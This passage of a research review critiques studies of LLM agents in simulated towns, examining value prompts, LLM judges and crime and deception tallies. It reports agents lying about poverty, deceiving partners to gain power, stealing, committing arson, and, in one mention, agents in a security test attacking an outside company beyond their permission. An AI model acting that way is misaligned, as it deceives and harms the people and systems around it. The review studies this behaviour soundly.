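Results from a larger version of the town suggest that scarcity does not fully explain the collapses. This version had 100 residents and a maximum output of 100 units. If it still had three factories, evenly spread workers would have run them at almost full capacity, so output would have roughly matched needs. Communities that embraced benevolence still grew, and those that rejected it still declined.

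The attack rule probably matters more. If every resident attacked one equally rich neighbour at random, up to 40% of the town would die on the first day. No rule discourages this, so only the residents' values and their fear of revenge restrain them. A value that stops residents from killing each other is therefore almost bound to be critical. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the harsh setting makes benevolence more important than it might be in a richer or better regulated society. Running the same community without the attack action would show how much of the benefit comes from sharing and how much from not killing.

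### What the prompts already contain

The prompt for removing benevolence also tells residents to act with indifference, "focusing on your own advantage and disregarding their well-being", so a resident that robs its neighbour is roughly following its instructions.

Other prompts replace one value with another. Residents who reject power are told to value equality and fairness, and those who reject tradition are told to prefer innovation and progress. The finding that communities do better without tradition could therefore mean that they do better when residents prefer innovation. That would be odd, because promoting stimulation, which is also about novelty, had the opposite effect. The difference may be due to the stimulation prompt also encouraging risk-taking.

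Zhang and colleagues say that they changed only the residents' values and used no role-playing directives. But the template for all residents puts the value under the heading "role" and includes an order, partly in capitals, to stay in character. Its examples of possible messages include an invitation to join an attack. These features may explain why the effects were so large, but they can't explain why the effects differed between values, because every version had the same features.

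The researchers checked the prompts with questionnaires. On a scale from 1 to 6, GPT-4o scored 5.5 for benevolence without a prompt, 5.9 with the promoting prompt and 1.2 with the rejecting one. This confirms that the model can answer in character, but not that it acts on the value in the town. The rejecting prompt also has a much stronger effect than the promoting one, since it lowers the score almost to the minimum, while the promoting prompt can hardly raise a score that is already close to the maximum.

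The researchers had GPT-5 read the logs in three-day segments and count seven kinds of conduct by residents. Promoting power correlated strongly with betrayal and deception (0.87 for each). It also increased power-seeking, which is unsurprising because the prompt tells residents to pursue dominance.

The deception is more interesting because the power prompt says nothing about lying, so GPT-4o had worked out for itself that lying would help it gain power. The private notes also give a better test of intent than most simulations allow, since GPT-5 was told to count a message as deceptive only if it contradicted what the sender believed or planned. For example, resident 15 noted that resident 0 was vulnerable, then invited it to join a "guaranteed attack" on resident 13. Resident 15 attacked resident 0 instead, with the message that it was seizing control "for our mutual benefit".

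GPT-5 was instructed to count a proposal for a joint attack as cooperation, so the correlation of 0.67 between promoting power and cooperation may come partly from agents teaming up to attack others.

### Several values in one community

CIVA changes one value at a time. *On the Dynamics of Multi-Agent LLM Communities Driven by Value Diversity* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), which shares three authors with CIVA, compares communities whose agents all hold the same values with communities whose agents hold different ones. The communities had 4, 10 or 30 agents, all running on Llama 3.1 70B. The researchers had the model write stories about ethical dilemmas, used a second model to remove implausible ones, and let each agent draw its values from the remaining stories instead of simply telling it what to value.

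In each uniform community, all the agents' values came from just one of Schwartz's four groups. Mixed communities covered all four, and control communities had no assigned values. Some agents had two values, but these were always neighbours on Schwartz's circle, so no agent had to balance two opposing values of its own. Strong conflicts could therefore arise only between agents.

For 25 rounds, the agents invited each other to one-on-one conversations about whatever they liked. Every five rounds, the researchers gave them a short survey to check whether their values had shifted. The researchers then asked each agent to propose two rules for a constitution, and the agents commented on each other's proposals without voting. Agents without assigned values formed loose ties that often ended after one or two conversations, while those with a single value formed tight clusters around shared values.

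Huang and colleagues conclude that diversity makes the agents' values more stable and their rules more creative, although extreme diversity makes a community unstable. The claim about stable values is plausible because an agent that meets disagreement has to restate its values, and those restatements enter its memory. However, a fair test has to compare agents with the same value in diverse and uniform communities, because an agent that is supposed to value power might drift back towards the model's usual kindness in either. The agents' constitution also never took effect, so they had nothing at stake. The experiment therefore can't show whether a mixed community would govern itself better or keep its values if food ran short.

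Other evidence suggests that agents become more alike when they are around other agents. In *Beyond Alignment*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave five agents the identities of Brazil, China, Mexico, Nigeria and New Zealand and had them answer 223 questions from the World Values Survey. The researchers measured diversity as the average distance between the agents' answers, on a scale from 0 (identical answers) to 100 (opposite extremes on every question).

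The most common human answers in the five countries are 44.1 points apart. None of the 18 models reached this distance when it ran all five agents. Gemini 2.5 Pro came closest at 36.1, while Claude Opus 4.7 reached 28.4 and GPT-5.4 reached 25.1. Some of this distance is noise, since random sampling alone produced distances of 7.0 to 15.2. Using different models for different countries raised the highest distance by less than two points.

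When the agents could see each other's answers before giving their own, they moved towards a consensus, and more rounds did not restore the lost diversity. Yet each agent moved slightly closer to its own country's typical answers. Both changes can happen together if the agents' initial errors were in different directions, so that correcting them made the answers more alike.

These findings may be compatible with those of Huang and colleagues. An agent can keep to its assigned values while the group becomes less varied, and reading someone's survey answers differs from choosing whom to talk to. But the findings show that a researcher who measures only individual faithfulness can miss a change in the group. Across the 18 models, the correlation between faithfulness and diversity was −0.12, though the confidence interval (−0.56 to 0.37) allows for a moderate relationship in either direction.

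### Personas from a real survey

The survey simulation by Atif and colleagues tests whether agents express their assigned values. Each of the 1,238 personas had a position on each of the two survey axes, details such as age, country, job and religion, and a randomly assigned communication style. Agents from different cultures held 3,895 conversations. Before each reply of up to 30 words, an agent guessed the other's values and decided whether to adapt, maintain or defend its own position.

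A model judge, Gemini 3 Flash, then rated each agent on a five-point scale for each axis. Strict scoring requires a clear lean towards the assigned side, while lenient scoring also accepts a balanced rating. The table gives percentages of agents.

| Measure | Assigned profiles | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemma-4-E4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful at the start, strict | – | 44.2 | 44.6 | 32.1 |
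| Faithful at the start, lenient | – | 52.5 | 47.5 | 37.1 |
| Drifted later, strict | – | 1.9 | 3.9 | 6.4 |
| Traditional and survival-oriented, final | 10.3 | 18.4 | 37.2 | 39.2 |
| Balanced on both axes, final | 19.8 | 13.0 | 7.7 | 6.6 |

A persuasive communication style was the strongest predictor of failure at the start, multiplying the odds of failure by about 3.3 with Gemini and Gemma and by 5.0 with GPT-4o. Perhaps an agent trying to win an argument chooses the points most likely to convince its opponent, whether or not its persona would believe them. If so, agents in simulated towns may be especially likely to abandon their assigned values, because they constantly plead for votes and credits.

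### The problem with the middle

Moderate personas are the most relevant to how agents balance values, but they are also the hardest to score. Applied literally, the strict rule would fail every persona that is balanced on either axis, because it counts a balanced label as a deviation. These personas make up at least 41% of the sample, with about 20% balanced on both axes and at least another 21% balanced on one and traditional on the other.

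However, Atif and colleagues can't have applied the rule this way throughout. In a smaller test with 82 personas, the published shares suggest that about 50 had a balanced position on at least one axis, yet 71% of the personas passed with GPT-4o. Some balanced personas must therefore have passed, but the paper doesn't explain how. Without that explanation, it is hard to tell how much of the failure rate comes from the agents and how much from the scoring.

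The final profiles do not depend on the pass rule, and they show the same weakness. The share of personas with a balanced position on both axes fell with every model, and by about two-thirds with Gemma. The format may be part of the reason, because a 30-word reply has room for about one argument. A moderate person might support water limits for farmers while worrying about their effect on small farms, but the agent has to choose a side in almost every reply even if its persona wouldn't.

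The smaller test used personas with only the assigned value positions and no demographic details. Strict faithfulness rose to 71% with GPT-4o, 68% with Gemini and 39% with Gemma. Atif and colleagues conclude that demographic details can interfere with assigned values. This is plausible, since a model given the persona of an elderly farm worker may follow a stereotype instead of the stated values.

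But the researchers spread the 82 personas across the combinations of positions, so secular profiles, which were uncommon in the full sample, made up about 27% of the smaller one. Their regression found that secular personas were easier to express faithfully. Running the same 82 personas with and without demographic details would separate the effect of those details from the effect of the mix of personas. The slight increase in GPT-4o's drift, from 1.9% to 3.7%, means little, because 3.7% of 82 is three agents.

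### Failure at the start or later change

Most of the growth in traditional, survival-oriented profiles that Atif and colleagues attribute to repeated conversations was probably there from the beginning, judging by their own data. Their population figures compare the assigned profile with the final one, so they combine agents' initial failure to match the assigned profile with later change. With Gemma, the traditional, survival-oriented group grew by 28.9 percentage points, but only 6.4% of agents drifted, so at least 22.5 points of the growth must have been present in the first two conversations. The same calculation gives at least 23.0 of 26.9 points for Gemini and at least 6.2 of 8.1 for GPT-4o.

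This assumes that the drift figures are right, and they are probably too low. The researchers compare an agent's first two conversations with its whole history, which includes those same two conversations. Suppose an agent has n conversations and changes its values right after the second. If the judge weighs all conversations equally, then

measured change = (1 − 2/n) × real change

With six conversations, which is about the average, a third of the change disappears, and with four, half of it does. If the agent changes only in the last of six conversations, a sixth of the change remains, which will rarely be enough to move the agent into another category.

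The judge also rated both periods in a single answer, which could make its two ratings more alike. The agents' instructions favour stability by repeating the assigned values at every turn and stating that values are "deeply ingrained" and take time to change, so low drift may reflect obedience as much as stable values.

The judge's errors also affect the two measures differently. Faithfulness compares a position calculated from survey answers with the judge's reading of a conversation, while drift compares two of the judge's readings. If the judge consistently mistakes an argument about crop prices for a survival orientation, many agents will seem to fail at the start, but none will seem to drift. Two human annotators agreed with the judge only moderately, so this could have happened. The contrast between frequent failure at the start and rare drift therefore comes partly from the method.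 A better test would have the judge rate the first two and the last two conversations separately, without knowing which were which.

Some systems go further and enforce retention. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Self-Interest*, give each agent a social type, from altruistic to competitive, with a permitted range for an angle:

angle = arctan(others' satisfaction / own satisfaction)

The angle is 45° when the agent considers others as satisfied as itself. If the angle leaves the permitted range, the software changes the agent's instructions to guide it back. Within the range, the agent chooses the activity that best satisfies its own desires. This is a neat way to make an agent balance its own interests with those of others, and it may well produce more believable characters. But because the software constantly corrects the agent, its behaviour provides little evidence about whether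 the model would stay in character without correction. The angle depends on outcomes as well as intentions, so an agent looks more altruistic when its neighbour becomes more satisfied for unrelated reasons.

### What assigned values reveal about a model's own

Assigning values to agents mostly tests how well a model can play a part. In CIVA, the same model, GPT-4o, ran towns where residents gave each other presents and towns where they killed each other. Neither outcome shows that the model itself is benevolent or murderous, but the killings do show that GPT-4o's safety training did not stop it from acting ruthlessly in a simulation when given a few sentences of instructions to do so.

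Cases where an agent doesn't adopt an assigned value might reveal more about the model's own values, because something else must be shaping the agent's behaviour. But in the survey simulation, moderate personas moved towards tradition and survival, which is puzzling because earlier studies that Atif and colleagues cite found that language models lean towards Western, educated and liberal views. The shift may be due to the discussion topics, many of which concern economic security, such as pensions, unemployment benefits and crop prices. Almost anyone who discusses these will sound concerned about economic security. Repeating the experiment with topics such as art or travel would show whether the shift comes from the models or the topics.

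Runs without assigned values are more direct evidence. In CIVA's communities without a value prompt, about 90% of the events that GPT-5 labelled as either cooperation or betrayal were cooperation, although some of those may have been joint attacks. These runs served only as a baseline, but they are arguably the most relevant to a company that deploys GPT-4o without a value prompt.

Several studies examine models' own preferences in this way. Tang and Yeh's *CoopValue* tested 24 models on 1,778 scenarios, about 40 for each of the 45 possible conflicts between two of Schwartz's ten values. The scenarios are divided between reciprocal, partly competitive and altruistic cooperation. The study compares the models' value preferences across these settings, which matters because a ranking measured in one kind of relationship may not hold in another. *Conformity, Inertia, and Value Alignment in Multi-Turn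 LLM Deliberation* examines group pressure by having GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash jointly assign blame in 1,000 everyday dilemmas from Reddit. Neither study makes agents face the consequences of their choices over weeks.

A 2025 study by Hua Shen, Nicholas Clark and Tanushree Mitra, which Atif and colleagues cite, found that models' stated values often differ from their choices in concrete situations. The survey simulation can't detect this difference because its agents only talk. CIVA could, because it has both questionnaires and actions, but Zhang and colleagues gave the questionnaires to the models separately, not to the residents during a run. Surveying the residents every few days would show whether those that score high on benevolence give more away, and whether their answers or their actions change first when food runs short.

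Researchers could test the model's own values more directly by deleting CIVA's value prompt halfway through a run and leaving everything else unchanged. If residents who had rejected benevolence stopped attacking each other, the prompt had been suppressing the model's usual restraint. If they continued, the cause would have to be their memories or the state of the town, and the memory reset described earlier would show which.

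## Open simulated towns that run for days or weeks

Open towns come close to that last experiment, because nobody tells the agents which values to hold. Each agent gets a job, an energy level that keeps falling and a long list of possible actions, and the researchers watch what it chooses. This setup can reveal more of the model's own priorities, but accidents of the design also have more influence on what the agents do. The most complete published example is Emergence World, the town where Kade robbed the arsonist Flora.

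### How Emergence World works

Akkil and colleagues at Emergence AI, a company that develops AI agents for businesses, ran five simulated towns in parallel for 15 days. The towns had the same ten residents, roles, map and starting credits, and differed only in the language model. Four towns each used a different model (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, OpenAI's GPT-5 mini and xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast), and the fifth used all four.

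The researchers chose cheaper models because ten agents acting for two weeks make many model calls, and newer models have since superseded all four. Claude Sonnet is a mid-sized model, while Gemini Flash, GPT-5 mini and Grok Fast are small or fast versions, so some of Claude's advantage may come from its size. Grok also ran with its reasoning switched off.

The town has more than 40 locations, and agents can take over 120 actions, which the software calls tools. Many tools work only in one place, so an agent has to walk to the town hall to vote and to the police station to file a complaint. The town's time and weather match New York's, and agents can read live news and search the internet. Each agent has to maintain its energy, knowledge, self-care and influence, but only a lack of energy can kill it.

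Agents have three memory systems, for events, diary entries and relationships. They can also write short statements of belief into what the prompt calls their "soul", and the prompt presents these as truths that override everything else. An agent can therefore rewrite its own values during a run. Comparing the statements from the first and last days would be one way to look for value drift, although an agent might write down a principle and not act on it.

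Any resident can propose adding or removing a law, tool or resident. A proposal passes if 70% of all agents support it, and the software then carries it out.

Akkil and colleagues say the rules prohibit theft, violence, arson, deception and hoarding. But the prompts, tool descriptions and constitution in their appendix prohibit only theft, violence and arson. They also define "soft violations", which include lying, as acts that break no explicit rule. So a resident that lied was probably not breaking any rule it had seen.

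The roles are also closer to assigned values than their titles suggest. Anchor, the "conflict mediator", is told to create conflict, including physical confrontations. Blackbox, the intelligence specialist, is told to take what it can and "weaponize" information. Lovely, the community anchor, is told to act as the town's memory and conscience.

### Five towns, five outcomes

The table shows the outcome of one run per town. The offence counts cover punches, thefts and arson, and come from the blog post by Akkil and colleagues announcing the results.

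| Town | Alive at the end | Offences | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 10 of 10 | 0 | 332 on 58 proposals, 98% in favour |
| Gemini | 10 of 10 | 683 | A moderate number, 55–85% in favour |
| GPT-5 mini | 0 of 10 (all dead within 7 days) | 2 | None |
| Grok | 0 of 10 (all dead within about 4 days) | 183 | Few before the town collapsed |
| Mixed | 3 of 10 | 352 | The most of any town, roughly 55% in favour |

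In the Grok town, Blackbox punched Anchor within hours of the start, and Anchor hit back in the same minute. About an hour later, Flora threatened Anchor and then robbed it. Five residents had committed offences by the end of the first day. The fight happened on the first evening, too early to be explained by the agents having ample time to develop distinct personalities. The researchers believe this is why the agents turned to crime, according to Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive*, and it may be true of some towns.

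The GPT-5 mini town had the second-fewest offences because its residents hardly did anything, so a score based only on crime would rate it highly. The residents failed to take the steps they needed to survive, and they voted on none of the proposals before them.

Offences in the Gemini town rose almost in a straight line for two weeks, yet nobody died, which doesn't fit the blog post's claim that agent societies either coordinate fully or collapse suddenly at a tipping point. The Claude town published almost as many posts as the Gemini town (249, compared with 281) without any violence, which weakens the blog post's suggestion of a trade-off between creativity and stability. That suggestion rests on the Gemini town having the richest ideas and the most violence, but "richest" is the researchers' own judgement.

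Akkil and colleagues describe the Claude town's 98% approval rate as rubber-stamping, although the voting rule may exaggerate the consensus. The proposer counts as one supporter, and a proposal passes automatically once six others agree. The average of 5.7 votes per proposal suggests that voting usually ended at that point. Up to three of the ten residents could have disagreed without voting.

Mira's death was the strangest. After the town's government and relationships broke down, Mira cast the deciding vote for its own removal, which it described in its diary as "the only remaining act of agency that preserves coherence". If we take the diary at face value, Mira valued coherence more than survival. But language models readily produce dramatic prose like this, and a single entry is weak evidence of a motive.

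### Law-abiding but dishonest

A *Fortune* headline (Angelo, 2026) calls Claude the safest model, which is fair if safety means no theft or violence. The ranking is almost reversed for honesty. Akkil and colleagues confirmed 18 false claims of poverty in the Claude town, 12 deceptions of all kinds in the mixed town, 5 in the Gemini town, 4 in the Grok town and none in the GPT-5 mini town.

The towns rank differently again when judged on other values. Residents of the mixed town transferred the most credits to each other, 4.4 per agent per day compared with 0.8 in the Claude town, but ended up with the most unequal wealth. The transfers are also ambiguous, since each may be a gift or payment for a vote.

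The totals overstate the evidence that Claude's town was the most dishonest. The Grok town lasted only about four days, and its agents stopped adding to the count once they died. The two towns had similar rates of deception per agent per day, around 0.12 for Claude and 0.10 for Grok. The totals also count one false plea to five neighbours as five deceptions, and Akkil and colleagues trace all 29 flagged messages in the Claude town to about six episodes. The safer conclusion is that a town can have no crime even though its agents deceive each other.

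Ignorance probably doesn't explain most of these claims, because the prompt shows each agent its own balance every turn. Mira, an agent in the Grok town, held about 15 credits while announcing that its energy was at 0% and begging for one more credit, but it never used its credits to recharge. Because it ran out of energy while still holding credits, Mira probably wasn't trying to defraud anyone and may have failed to act on what its prompt said.

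Akkil and colleagues leave out of their count the other 11 flagged messages in the Claude town, which concern two declared experiments. In one experiment, Anvil told Spark to publish a false claim so they could measure the town's response. The residents had passed a law on the first day requiring public research claims to be testable, and later laws rewarded such tests. Human researchers sometimes deceive people too, but they usually need approval from an ethics board and explain the deception afterwards.

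In the daily figures, which start on March 29, the judge flagged nothing in the Claude town until April 7, the tenth day. It then flagged 29 messages in eight days. In a one-week test, the town would have had a perfect record on honesty as well as crime. The paper argues that a town's outcome is essentially fixed within the first week, but this part of the outcome wasn't visible by then.

The late start doesn't show that the agents' values had drifted. Credits may have become scarcer, or one agent's successful plea may have given others the idea. The judge also failed to process up to 200 of the town's actions, which might include earlier lies. Plotting the residents' balances around April 7 would be an easy first check for scarcity.

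It is also unclear why agents that never stole were willing to lie. They may have cared about rules more than about their neighbours, in which case a written ban on false claims of poverty should stop the lying. Or they may have avoided theft because the tool's description called it criminal, while no such warning appears when an agent writes a message. Adding the ban to half of a new set of runs would help separate rule-following from honesty, though each version would need several runs.

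### Checking the judge against the ledger

To find the lies, Akkil and colleagues gave all 70,489 logged actions to Gemini 2.5 Flash in batches of 50. They then checked each message it flagged as deceptive against the town's records, which include every credit transfer, vote and action.

| Town | Flagged as deception | Wrong | Impossible to check | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 29 | 0 | 0 | 18, plus 11 in declared experiments |
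| Gemini | 16 | 3 | 8 | 5 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok | 8 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Mixed | 28 | 7 | 9 | 12 |

Fewer than half of the flags in the mixed and Gemini towns survived. A common mistake was to treat a true accusation as a lie. When a resident of the Gemini town complained that Anvil had stolen five credits and committed arson, the judge called this a fabrication, although the log showed that Anvil had done both.

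This kind of mistake is more common in towns with more crime, because more victims make accusations and the judge counts some of those victims as liars. The Claude town had no crimes and so no such accusations. A researcher without a ledger therefore couldn't correct the counts by dividing them all by the same number.

Nobody could check some of the flags, including boasts such as "I rewrote the ledger", something no tool in the town allows. If all nine uncheckable flags in the mixed town were lies, its total would rise to 21, above the Claude town's 18.

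The judge was also unreliable at counting crimes. Over the whole run, it flagged 414 actions in the Grok town, which had 183 recorded offences, and 23 in the GPT-5 mini town, which had 2. It overcounted partly because it treated failed attempts, and even diary entries about a theft, as separate violations.

The messages and the ledger differed especially sharply on corruption. Residents of the Grok town made about 25 offers to buy votes and offered five bribes. Across all five towns, only two vote trades and no bribes went through, and the recipient of one trade later disowned and refunded it. A judge that read only the messages would have described the Grok town as thoroughly corrupt. But a failed offer still shows what an agent is willing to do, so a study of values should report both offers and completed deals.

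Records from these simulations can also be misleading. Akkil and colleagues count as confirmed misinformation an agent's reference to Lux, a resident of the mixed town who did not exist. But the town hall had marked a proposal to create Lux as implemented, and the survivors had published a letter of welcome. If the agent mentioned Lux after that decision, it may have had good reason to believe Lux existed.

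The audit also provides little evidence about lies the judge missed. The judge received at most 300 characters of detail per action, which makes misleading omissions hard to spot, and it came from the same company as the agents in the Gemini town. To estimate how many lies it missed, the researchers would have to check a random sample of the messages it did not flag.

These problems are likely to be worse in studies that rely on a judge alone, such as the survey simulation by Atif and colleagues, in which agents only talk. CIVA's private notes partly substitute for a ledger because the judge can compare them with what an agent tells others. The best remedy is to decide before the run which claims matter most and have the software record the facts needed to check them.

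### 237 offences or 352?

The paper and the press give different crime totals for the mixed town. For example, heise's *Research simulation* reports more than 350, which matches the 352 in the company's blog post, but the paper's breakdown by agent adds up to 237. Neither the paper's text nor the post explains the difference of 115.

The figures may differ because the higher one includes threats. The paper's official definition covers only punches, thefts and arson, but a copy of the project's GitHub page, where Akkil and colleagues describe their measures, includes intimidation too. However, the lower figure also includes at least one threat, since one of Kade's three offences was intimidation.

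The breakdown may instead be incomplete. It lists 28 fires for Flora, while the paper's account of the episode gives 56, including 12 on day 12. By day 10, Kade was already accusing Flora of burning 27 buildings. If Kade's count was right, adding the 12 fires on day 12 brings Flora's total to at least 39. But even doubling every agent's fires would add only 55 offences, less than half the missing offences.

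The two totals could also come from different runs, because the researchers ran each town several times. According to the post, offences levelled off after April 8. If the run started on March 29, Flora's 12 fires on day 12 happened on April 9, which would be surprising if offences had already levelled off.

None of these explanations fully reconciles the numbers. The breakdown by agent is the only source on who did what, but the post, unlike the breakdown, gives totals for all five towns. Either can be useful, but a number from one may not measure the same thing as a number from the other, which affects the paper's best-known claim.

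### Did the agents influence each other?

Akkil and colleagues argue that safety is a property of the whole population and not just of each model, because the same model behaved differently around different agents. A simple test is to calculate how many offences the mixed town would have had if every agent had offended at the same rate as in its own model's town. The expected column below shows those rates multiplied by the number of actions. The action counts for Gemini and GPT-5 mini are estimates from the published rates.

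| Model in the mixed town | Agents | Actions | Offences expected | Offences recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 3 | about 5,200 | about 276 | 219 |
| Grok | 3 | 2,277 | about 105 | 10 |
| GPT-5 mini | 2 | about 1,000 | about 4 | 5 |
| Claude | 2 | 8,168 | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 10 | about 16,600 | about 385 | 237 |

The recorded total is 38% below the expected one, and most of the gap comes from Grok. If the true total is 352, the gap shrinks to 9%, but Grok's rate would probably still be far below the 4.6% in its own town. If the missing 115 offences were distributed among the agents in the same proportions as the recorded ones, Grok's rate would rise only from 0.4% to about 0.7%. The difference would disappear only if an implausibly large share of the missing offences came from the Grok agents.

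Grok agents seem to have behaved better when they shared a town with other models' agents, at least in this run. Akkil and colleagues suggest that the norms of a "low-violation majority" restrained them. But elsewhere in the paper, they praise the Claude agents for continuing their research among a "high-violation majority" in the same town.

Retaliation offers a simpler explanation. Suppose each offence provokes r further offences on average. One unprovoked offence then leads to a total of

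1 + r + r² + … = 1 / (1 − r)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that each offence in a town of quick-tempered agents provokes 0.9 more on average (r = 0.9). Each unprovoked punch then leads to ten offences in total, counting the punch itself. Among neighbours who never hit back, the total is one. Offences can therefore fall tenfold without any agent becoming less willing to start a fight. The violence in the Grok town's log came largely in chains of retaliation, which fits this explanation. This would still be peer influence, but it would give a company reason to separate agents that provoke each other rather than rely on good neighbours as role models.

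Roles could also explain part of the drop. The 4.6% rate is an average over all ten roles, but the Grok agents in the mixed town played only the scientist, capability architect and intelligence specialist. Gemini agents played Anchor and Flora, who had been in the Grok town's first fights. According to the paper, offence rates depend on the model and not the role, but in the mixed town Flora offended in 7.8% of its actions and Anchor in 0.6%, although both ran on Gemini. The fairest comparison would use the same three residents in both towns.

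There is much less evidence that living among badly behaved agents made Claude worse. Only Kade adopted coercive tactics, in a single episode aimed at the agent that had burned its home, although the blog post refers to "Claude-based agents" in the plural. Kade committed no offences in its 1,826 actions in the Claude town, but at its mixed-town rate it would have been expected to commit only about 1.3, with roughly a one-in-four chance of committing none. Counting the three linked acts as one episode raises that chance to almost two in three. Kade's clean record in the Claude town therefore doesn't show that the mixed town changed its behaviour.

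Kade also did not keep offending or target residents who had done nothing to it, as it might have if it had adopted its neighbours' norms. Lovely, the other Claude agent, lived among the same arsonists and committed no offence in about 4,000 actions. On day 12 it was still carrying out its role, publishing a statistical study of the town's aggression and placing bricks in a monument to the dead.

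Claude agents did better on honesty in the mixed town. The audit confirmed no lies by them there, compared with 18 in the all-Claude town. The four messages that the judge had flagged in the mixed town were all open offers of credits for votes. With only two Claude agents and a handful of episodes, this difference could easily be chance, but the evidence for it is about as strong as the evidence that mixed company made Claude more criminal.

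A better test would put one Grok agent among nine Claude agents and one Claude agent among nine Grok agents, then repeat both towns with the roles swapped. Adding scripted neighbours who never retaliate would show how much of Grok's improvement comes from having no one to fight.

### Did the tools invite the crimes?

Critics of these towns can reasonably object that the agents committed arson because the designers gave them a tool called "arson_building". In the tool's description, the designers call arson an extreme crime but instruct agents to use the tool "only if your character is driven to destruction, revenge, or chaos". That reads like a stage direction, so a model may treat the task as writing an exciting story.

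The prompt even lists punching among the physical interactions that restore an agent's influence, then warns that violence is criminal. This creates a conflict between influence and the law. An agent that throws a punch may therefore be meeting a need that the designers gave it rather than showing a spontaneous taste for violence. The prompt offers no such benefit for arson, so Flora's fires are harder to excuse.

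The main reply is that every town had the same tools and descriptions, yet the Claude residents never used the harmful tools, so the descriptions alone can't explain why some models committed hundreds of offenses. They could still explain part of the difference if some models more readily treat a description as a cue for drama. In that case the towns measure how suggestible a model is as well as how much it values the law.

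Akkil and colleagues say they included the tools to create genuine moral dilemmas, and a town without them couldn't be used to test whether agents resist temptation. Companies also give real agents tools that can do damage, such as ones that delete files or send money. But the documentation for the town's tools mentions revenge, which is rare in documentation for real tools.

The sensible next step is to vary the wording of the tool descriptions. One version of the town could keep the current descriptions, another could say only what each tool does, and a third could add that the action will harm others. If Gemini committed far fewer offences in the second version, the current wording caused many of them. A large effect is plausible, since Ye and colleagues found that bullet points alone can greatly change cooperation.

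The prompt also tells each agent which model powers its "brain". A model trained on text about Grok's reputation for provocation might act provocatively when told it is Grok. Researchers could easily test this by removing that line or giving some agents the wrong model name.

IKHOS, a smaller project that began running in April 2026, has no destructive tools. Four agents, on models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, share a world where they can walk, build, write, make music and vote. Every action draws on a common pool of "attention", which regrows over time but can run out. As in GovSim, an agent can be selfish by using more than its share, but here the agents also vote on the rules for using the pool. Voting is quadratic, so casting n votes on an issue uses n² credits (nine credits for three votes). An agent that pushes hard on one issue therefore has far fewer credits left for others.

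The design takes unusual care to keep software changes from being mistaken for changes in the agents. In each 30-day cycle, the world has 14 days to settle and then runs normally for 16 days. Most software changes must wait for a two-day break between cycles. The observing models classify each pattern they find as coming from the agents or from the software. If they attribute more than 30% of the patterns to the software, the project will draw no conclusions about the agents from that cycle.

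IKHOS had no findings about values by the spring of 2026. Two trial runs, meant to test the software, produced only detections below the project's confidence threshold, and the first full cycle had yet to start. The design also has weaknesses. With only one agent per company, nobody can tell whether a habit comes from the model or from that particular resident. Anthropic's models also play one of the residents, arbitrate disputes and fill several of the observing roles.

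Leaving out weapons makes selfishness easier to interpret, since no tool prompts it. But an agent that never burns anything in IKHOS may just have no way to do so. Running the same models in simulations with and without such tools would show whether agents that overuse a common pool also steal when they can.

### One run, live news and a company's interest

Each row of the results is a single observation. Akkil and colleagues decline to rank the models, but they say the general behaviour of each town was the same in repeated runs. This gives some reassurance about differences as large as the one between zero and 683 offences, but much less about Kade's thefts or the 18 lies, which are the kind of detail that could change from run to run. Even a short table of survivors and offences in every run would make the results much stronger.

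Live news could explain why offences rose on a particular day, but it can hardly explain why they rose in one town and not another, because all five towns ran on the same dates with the same news and weather feeds. The agents' own internet searches are less controlled, since residents of different towns could read different pages. Replication is a bigger problem, because a run in another month has different news. Researchers can switch the feeds off, so they could measure the feeds' effect by comparing runs with and without them.

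The company's financial interest deserves more weight, because it sells agent systems to businesses and may profit if customers accept the blog post's argument. The post concludes that purely neural approaches can't reliably constrain agents and that "formally verified safety architectures" must become a foundation of autonomous systems. In such an architecture, software checks a set of conditions before carrying out an action and blocks the action if they don't hold.

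Akkil and colleagues deserve credit for reporting their judge's mistakes in detail and publishing their prompts, which makes much of the criticism above possible. Their case for verified software also has independent support. Abdullah X's guard, for instance, stopped every forbidden transfer that agents attempted. But none of the five towns, including the one with the best record on crime, had such a guard against theft or arson, so the experiment can't show how much one would help.

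The paper's theoretical argument has a similar gap. It relies partly on a 2024 proof by Wolf and colleagues that a suitable prompt can bring out any behaviour a model has some chance of producing. The proof shows that training can't guarantee safety against a determined attacker, but it doesn't establish how often ordinary neighbours will happen to produce such a prompt in two weeks.

A guard would also miss the Claude town's main failing, false pleas of poverty. Software can block a theft by checking who owns each credit, but to block a false plea it would have to interpret the message and compare it with the sender's balance. Doing that for free-form text would require another language model, and the judge audit shows how unreliable such a model can be.

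Newer and stronger models may behave differently. Akkil and colleagues have announced a second season on their project page, with Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.2 Reasoning, GPT-5.4 and another mixed town. If they keep the same prompts, it will show whether the agents in the Claude town again behave well for a week before becoming dishonest. Other agents, such as those in AI Digest's *AI Village dataset*, have their own computers and deal with the real world instead of a simulated town.

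## What agents do in real settings

Outside a simulation, an agent's choices can lose real people money or waste their time, and those people can respond in ways no designer planned. Four cases since 2025 are documented well enough to compare with the simulations. In AI Village, agents pursue shared goals on the open internet. In Project Vend, an agent ran an office shop. Moltbook is a social network for AI agents. In the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, agents in a cybersecurity test attacked an outside company.

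| Case | Values in conflict | Length | Agents | Observers | Missing from the published record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Village | Task success against honesty and strangers' time | Since April 2025 | 4 at first, later 27 | The organisers and outside writers | How many messages were accurate |
| Project Vend | Profit against pleasing customers | About a month, then several more | 1, later 3 | The two companies that ran it | How many attempts to manipulate the agent failed |
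| Moltbook | Keeping a persona against winning approval | Two weeks to a month per study | 55,932 in one study, 148,000 in another | Outside researchers | Which posts humans prompted |
| Hugging Face incident | Task success against staying within permission | One week studied | About 1,200, out of tens of thousands launched | OpenAI and invited investigators | What the other agents did |

### AI Village

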